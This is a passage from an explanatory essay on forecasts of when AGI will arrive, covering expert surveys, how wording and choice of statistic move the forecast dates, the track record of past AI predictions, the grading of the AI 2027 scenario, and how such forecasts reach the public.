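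| Metaculus (October 2026) | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's inputs (August 2026) | Automated Coder | May 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Just under 50% chance in 2027 |
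| Hassabis (October 2026) | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Amodei (January 2025) | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| Altman (October 2025) | A "legitimate AI researcher" | By 2028 |
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 (missed) |
| State of AI Report 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |

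Some of the rows are compatible. An AI company could replace its programmers in 2028 even if no system beat top professionals in every office occupation at a reasonable price until 2050, the year the expert panel forecasts for AGI. The panel itself expects AI to do 8-hour software tasks reliably in 2030, twenty years before AGI.

But different definitions cannot explain the whole gap between the forecasts, because TED-AI is at least as demanding as the panel's version of AGI in most respects. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds by the end of 2027, and the panel gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. Part of the gap exists because the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The forecasts also rest on different conditions. The panel's members had to allow for laws, wars and recessions, while the AI Futures Project assumes that no one deliberately slows companies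 down.

The largest disagreement is probably about what happens after AI automates coding. Two forecasters could both expect an Automated Coder in 2028, yet one could expect AGI in 2029 and the other in 2050. The first might think that automated research will speed up further research, so that AI soon acquires the judgement it now lacks, while the second might think that judgement comes from years of slow feedback in hospitals, courts and factories. They could agree about every measurement taken so far and still give different dates, because no system has yet gone through the stage they disagree about.

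Forecasters with different starting assumptions respond to the same news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same event, the automation of most purely cognitive work. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community. Everyone who published a revision between January and April 2026 moved the date earlier again. Kokotajlo's dates stayed among the earliest throughout, and those of Ege Erdil, who doubts short timelines, stayed among the latest.

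Forecasts also depend on who makes them. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022 a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus's definition. A year later Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest could be because learning more about AI leads people to expect AGI sooner, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to study AI, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

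## How wording and choice of statistic move the date

The date a group gives for AGI depends partly on the question's wording. In one survey, two random samples from the same group of AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for almost the same event.

### Every task or every occupation

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent in October 2023 to everyone the researchers could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The preprint of the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from about 18,500 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. The researchers kept the description vague so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would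 not be more likely to reply.

Each person received a random selection of the questions. Of these people, 1,714 were asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help, and 774 were asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The instructions for both questions were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

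The combined answers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. This is odd, because an occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks. Machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Earlier rounds of the survey produced the same pattern.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
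| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason but offer several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so people who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters.

Disasters are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reran the survey team's method and got an 80% chance of HLMI and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2110. To bring 80% down to 50%, there would have to be a 37.5% chance that disasters delay automation past 2110, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Even then, the 20% date for HLMI would move only from 2031 to about 2037, well before the 20% date of 2051 for FAOL.

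The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, most often one in their own field, computing or mathematics. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. The survey team could test this by dropping the earlier questions for half the respondents.

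Grace and colleagues suspect that some people also misread the question and, despite the instruction about adoption, took FAOL to mean that employers had actually replaced their workers. Sarma and colleagues' report for RAND makes the same mistake, describing FAOL as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability.

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks most of the researchers had no settled view and formed one when asked. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than to let "homosexuals" serve. A researcher who builds vision software may never have considered when machines will do every job, so a small change in wording can change the answer a lot.

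### A year or a probability

The survey team also asked the question in two forms. Half the people gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. If people had settled forecasts, the two forms would produce consistent answers. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years, for example, would answer "20 years" to the first and "50%" to the second.

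The researchers' answers were inconsistent as a group. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043. But those who gave a probability of HLMI by 2043 put it at a median of 30%, and the median probability did not reach 50% until 2063.

Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and found that people who named years expected HLMI in 17 years, while people who named probabilities expected it in 34. They gave the two question forms equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate, so the published date of 2047 combines the first group's 2040 with the second group's 2057.

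Wording can have an even larger effect on small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first gave them the odds of some other unlikely events.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

Each person gave only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves year by year. The average curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, which may differ from the middle person's date. For example, if three people give chances of 1%, 5% and 90% for some year, the average is 32% but the middle answer is 5%.

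Averaging the years themselves would be much worse. A few people answered "never", which the team coded as 100 million years, so the mean answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance is about 784,000 years from now, compared with a median of 70 years.

Adamczewski argues that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are two wordings of one question. He pooled the answers to both with equal weight and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Most of the move from the original HLMI date of 2047 to 2073 comes from the pooling, because his method gives about the same 50% date as the original when applied to HLMI alone. He also recommends showing how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

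The same answers can therefore support 2047, 2073 or 2116, and readers mostly see the earliest. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the preprint and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. When the journal version came out in October 2025, the trade news site PYMNTS ran the headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*.

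By then the answers were two years old. They record what researchers thought in October 2023, and opinion has probably moved again since, because the HLMI date had dropped by 13 years in the 14 months before that. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said the results would come soon, but it does not appear to have published them. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

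Comparisons with other surveys also need care because "HLMI" has had several definitions. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, it meant machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than doing every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 survey changed the definition too.

### The most likely year and the median

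The single most likely year in a forecast, its mode, can come well before the median. Here is an invented forecast for AGI.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 14% | 22% |
| 2028 | 12% | 34% |
| 2029 | 9% | 43% |
| 2030 | 8% | 51% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 71% |
| 2036–2050 | 14% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

This forecaster's mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, is 2027, but she gives that year a 14% chance. Her median is 2030. The mode often comes before the median in forecasts with a long tail of late dates, which statisticians call right-skewed.

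Her median can also move later without any change in her reasoning. If 2027 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else, the remaining 78% becomes her whole forecast. Half of it lies before the middle of 2033, so her median becomes about three years later.

Newspapers confused the mode and the median when reporting on *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The year in the title was the authors' mode. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that their medians for AGI were later. The table treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the project does.

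| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Change in median | From 2027 to the new median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

Both men had moved their dates later, but measuring from 2027 would exaggerate the change. The AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* all compared the old mode with a figure from its new model. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

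The new figure was the model's output with every input set to its median value, so it was not a true median either. Such a figure can be far from the median of the outputs. Suppose a project has three phases, and each is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. Adding the median for each phase gives 6 years, but the median total is 12, because there is a 70% chance that at least one phase takes 9 years. The project's website also used Lifland's inputs by default, and the newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

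This is the forecasters' own account of the coverage, and they accept part of the blame. They had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and had put the mode in the scenario's title.

### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Some forecast dates assume that the event will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. A headline like "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits that assumption.

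To remove the condition, multiply. Let q be the chance that AGI comes before 2100, and let G(t) be the chance that it has come by year t, assuming that it comes before 2100. The overall chance by year t is then

F(t) = q × G(t)

F reaches 50% when G reaches 0.5/q, which is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. In the experts' figures, G rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, and 62.5% is halfway between those percentages. If the probability is spread evenly over those fifteen years, the overall 50% date is about 2057. If the probability per year declines gradually over the period, the date is perhaps a year earlier.

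The result depends heavily on q. The next table keeps the same G and changes only the chance that AGI comes before 2100.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Overall 50% date |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 90% | 2053 |
| 80% | 2057 |
| 70% | 2063 |
| 60% | 2077 |
| Below 50% | Not before 2100 |

Two people who both "expect AGI in 2050" in the conditional sense could therefore disagree by decades about when AGI is more likely than not to have arrived.

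The 2057 figure is also approximate because multiplying the median answers to two questions does not generally give the median of the products. Here is an example with three invented experts.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| **Median** | **80%** | **50%** | **10%** |

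Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, but the median expert's overall chance is 10%. The panel's answers are probably less scattered than this. To get an exact figure, the institute would have to multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

The date also depends on who has to recognise AGI. The panel forecast when most of its own members would, but other forecasts rely on one person's verdict. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

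### Possible, in use, or changing society

Headlines often drop two more conditions. One is that nobody slows the work down. The AI Futures Project's forecasts from August 2026 assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a milestone by May 2028 on that assumption, but also sees a 30% chance that a law or an agreement between companies will delay it past that date, her overall probability for May 2028 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. If a newspaper prints the date without the assumption, readers will think she is more confident than she is.

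The survey of AI authors went further and asked only what would be feasible. For individual tasks, Grace and colleagues defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-funded laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to. Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to, so a milestone could count as reached before anyone had built the system.

The other condition concerns what kind of event the date is for. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three:

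- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** people use the ability in widely available products or in their ordinary work.
- **Transformation:** AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because computer scientists usually forecast when AI will reach a capability, while economists usually forecast when it will cause a transformation. The claim that AGI is a turning point in history depends on the transformation, but most short timelines give dates for a capability.

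The delay between a technology's introduction and its widespread use varies. American factories took decades to gain much from electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will recur, because very capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

The AI authors expected some delay between HLMI and its larger effects. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the chances were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. Someone who accepts 2047 for HLMI could therefore put the turning point in the 2070s.

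Which date to use also depends on the decision. A government worried about AI-designed weapons has to prepare for when the capability first exists, since one system in one laboratory could be dangerous. A ministry planning retraining schemes can wait for signs of deployment and will have more time to adjust.

### What to ask about a quoted date

A reader who sees a date for AGI can ask:

- What has to happen, and who decides whether it has?
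- Is the date for a machine that someone could build, a machine in use, or a change in society?
- Is it the most likely year, the 50% date or something else, and what chance does the forecaster give to much earlier and much later dates?
- What does the forecast take for granted, such as that AGI will come this century or that nobody will slow it down?
- When did people answer, how did the question go, and how widely did they disagree?
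- If the date has "moved", are both figures the same statistic for the same event from the same people?

The 2047 headline comes from an October 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers. They disagreed widely, but on average they gave a 50% chance that by 2047 it would be possible to build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, provided that nothing seriously disrupted science.

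## How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive since the 1950s, and the predicted dates that have passed were almost all too early. In recent years forecasters have more often underestimated progress, at least on questions with clear answers, such as how well AI would do on a test or how much AI companies would earn.

### Predictions from the 1950s to the 1980s

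Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". They expected machines to handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", but they gave no date for this, according to Muehlhauser (2016), who traced famous AI predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy. They did set a deadline of about ten years for specific feats, such as a computer becoming world chess champion. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) remarks on how much change they expected in that time. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

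Simon's best-known prediction was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, dates it to 1965, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that employers would gain more by using machines elsewhere. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. The prediction still failed as worded, since no machine in 1980 or 1985 could do more than a small fraction of human work.

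I. J. Good changed his forecast several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In his 1965 paper, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date had moved from 1979 to 1994.

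The most extreme prediction of the period may have been made up. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot, quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" "in from three to eight years". Other researchers told Darrach that this was wishful and that they would need 15 years. Minsky denied the quotation, wrote a long rebuttal and later called it "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggests that the robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also too optimistic.

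In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010", in the Archive's wording. He estimated how much computing the brain does and extended the trend in hardware to find when computers would match it. According to the Archive, hardware reached that level roughly on schedule, but computers still lacked humanlike abilities.

These quotations are famous partly because they were bold. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022.

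### Always twenty years away

According to a popular joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if it was a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

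Such a date makes the forecaster's work look important, with little risk of embarrassment during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake, which both men accept. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in a spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

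| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In most groups, forecasts still cluster, although over a wider range of dates, and the groups differ greatly. People who work on AGI expect it much sooner than people outside the field.

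The database also has problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions, which leaves out duplicates and entries collected in a biased way. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts, people who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys. The cluster may therefore reflect who publishes predictions more than what researchers believe.

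Forecasts that cluster can still be right. Someone who said "twenty years" in 2010, for example, could still be right. The median date in the database is 2030, both before and after cleaning, and Metaculus users now give the same year for general AI.

### Test scores and mathematics

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were resolved first. Four of the 38 were about AI's performance on tests, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

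| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not simply underrate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming no change or by extending the current trend.

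Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. He estimated that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also graded his own forecasts and found that most of his misses had predicted progress that was too slow.

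Another group did much better. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI, surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The next table shows their median forecasts alongside two that Todd made in August 2025 for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

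| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Survey respondents, for the end of 2025** | | |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
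| **Todd, for the end of 2026** | | |
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |

The survey respondents forecast a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026, although Todd expected faster progress than most of his panel. Whether "everyone" underestimated AI therefore depends on which forecasters are counted. People who followed AI closely and expected fast progress were often about right.

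Todd says he made two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by a steady number of percentage points. A low score that doubles at regular intervals goes from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to go from 2% to 4%, but he had expected it to reach only about 12% in that time.

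Forecasts about original mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of progress that nobody can date because it depends on a new idea instead of steady work, and they warned that AGI might be similar.

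### Revenue and effects on society

Forecasters, even bullish ones, missed by more on revenue than on test scores. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion. Their forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given $22 billion from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion. The remaining gap of more than $8 billion arose because revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in a year.

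A year later, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, which may prove too high.

Forecasters overestimated some of AI's wider effects and underestimated others. The survey respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did so. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A forecaster could have been right about this even after badly misjudging every test in the tables.

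### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, made enough specific predictions for the project to grade its own accuracy. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast events moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means that something took twice as long as predicted. The overall pace for 2025 was about 65%. By August 2026 the project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, which Todd considers one of the best records of any forecast.

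The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the predictions. Averaging all 15 individually gave a pace of 75% for 2025, but seven of them were about computing power. The authors preferred to average by category, which gave the lower result.

| *AI 2027*'s prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
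| Leading company's revenue at $18 billion a year in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Largest company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research, largely because its starting figure for early 2025 was too high. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's main AI projects in mid-2026, but there is no sign of that. A graph of the length of task that AI could complete contained an error. Actual growth was 66% of the pace drawn on the graph, but 104% of the pace the authors' model should have produced.

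Some errors were inevitable in such a detailed story. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the authors tried to get the main points right and knew that many details were individually unlikely. A story that always chose the most likely next step would also include too few upheavals. For example, an upheaval with a 3% chance each month probably won't happen in any given month, but it has a 52% chance of happening within two years.

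The pace gives a rough way to update the forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would happen between 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, it would run from about March 2027 to the spring of 2028. The calculation assumes that the pace holds steady, but the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and staff to slow. More importantly, the project has graded only predictions about events before the intelligence explosion that made *AI 2027* famous, so the forecast for 2027 could be completely wrong even if the scenario is nearly right about 2025 and 2026.

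### From short-term accuracy to long-term accuracy

Even one year ahead, people who follow AI for a living are often wrong. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It is too early to grade most predictions about AGI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and that question is still open. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that openly available models would fall away), and four as still open or too early to judge.

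In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Accurate forecasters may still have an advantage on long-term questions, which have no answers yet, but identifying the most accurate people would not show a reader which long-term view to adopt. Similarly, Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

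One reason is that people disagree about what the tests show. Lifland and Ege Erdil could expect the same score on a coding test and draw different conclusions from it, because Erdil thinks such scores reveal less about progress towards AGI. Rapid progress on tests is therefore only weak evidence against Erdil's view, though it is strong evidence against a prediction that progress on tests would be slow.

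The recent surprises are also less independent than they look, because faster improvement in language models could produce all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters may therefore have made one bad miss instead of four. If the results were unrelated, their probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. With a common cause, they might have put that chance as high as 2.3%, the figure they gave for the least likely result.

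Still, the surprises should change long-term forecasts to some degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 2024 a reader thought there was a 20% chance that AI was on a fast path and an 80% chance that it was on a slow one. She thought test scores as high as today's had a 60% chance of occurring on the fast path and 10% on the slow one. Having seen the scores, she should raise her probability of the fast path to 60%. If AGI by 2035 has a 30% chance on the fast path and 2% on the slow one, her overall probability of AGI by 2035 rises from about 8% to 19%. She should still think it unlikely, because she gives it only a 30% chance even on the fast path.

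Forecasts of AGI have changed a great deal. In 2021, Metaculus users predicted that general AI would arrive in 2049. They predicted 2037 a year later and 2033 by 2023. Their forecast then barely changed for two years before moving up to 2030. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which reports these figures on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that such changes do not reveal the true date. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons, but he could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years.

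### From old failures to present forecasts

Sceptics, by contrast, argue that today's predictions of human-level AI are probably wrong because people have wrongly predicted it for nearly seventy years.

The list of failed forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. As long as nobody has built AGI, every expired forecast must have failed, whether AGI is one year away or a hundred. The Archive also collects only failed and open predictions, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. It counts Vinge's prediction as having failed in 2023, although he gave 2030 as his latest date.

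A late forecast can still be right about what is possible. The 1957 chess prediction came true after 40 years instead of ten. If Simon's prediction about "any work" also took four times as long as he expected, it would come true in 2040. One example can't show how late such forecasts usually are, but 2040 is well within the range that forecasters give today.

The old failures justify distrust of some methods. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets such feedback about AGI. Simon and Good relied mostly on intuition. Moravec used a real trend, but he then had to guess what level of computing power would produce humanlike abilities. Forecasters who extend METR's time horizons must still guess what time horizon would correspond to humanlike abilities. They are better placed than Moravec in one respect, because their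 trend measures what AI can do rather than how fast computers run.

Muehlhauser thinks a careful investigator in the 1960s would probably have sided with the doubters. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI's methods in 1965 that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. In 1961, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said that computers did badly at "pattern recognition, judgment, insight, and the like". Computers now recognise patterns very well, and the proofs of 2026 are hard to explain without something like insight, but METR's tests still found AI weak at judgement in November 2026.

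## How the forecasts are presented to the public

Most people hear about these forecasts through headlines, interviews or essays by company leaders, rather than by reading the surveys and models behind them. These accounts usually combine a near date, an undefined threshold and a comparison with one of the largest changes in history.

### A near date and a vast comparison

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The phrase is imprecise, although it sounds like a countdown, since 2,000 days from then is March 2030 and 4,000 days is September 2035. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists it among the industry's many shifting dates. The essay's title presents the change as a new era comparable to the Stone Age.

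The next year, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary of a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He wrote that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, but would probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in other important ways. Almost any decade would fit that description. The essay also makes predictions that can be checked. It said that 2026 would probably bring systems able to find novel insights, and the mathematical proofs of that year support this prediction.

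Other forecasters use similar comparisons. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says "a country of geniuses in a data center" is just a few years away. He has described elsewhere the abilities he means, but people usually quote only the slogan. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) open *AI 2027* by predicting that within ten years superhuman AI will have changed the world even more than the Industrial Revolution did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called AI more profound than electricity or fire.

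Headlines and summaries simplify forecasts further. In November 2026, the news site Defense One ran the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year" over a story by Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*. Two months earlier, the summary of Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) included the warning that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". Phrases such as "could" and "as soon as" give the early end of a forecast without its probability. The Defense One headline would be just as accurate if the experts gave superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving in 2027 and a median arrival date of 2045.

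### Inevitability, race, abundance and catastrophe

Speakers also frame the forecast in ways that suggest what people should do about it. Calling the change inevitable, for example, implies that people can only adapt to it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, while AI advances "at a lightning pace". In this comparison, the speed of AI is a given and the slowness of government is the problem.

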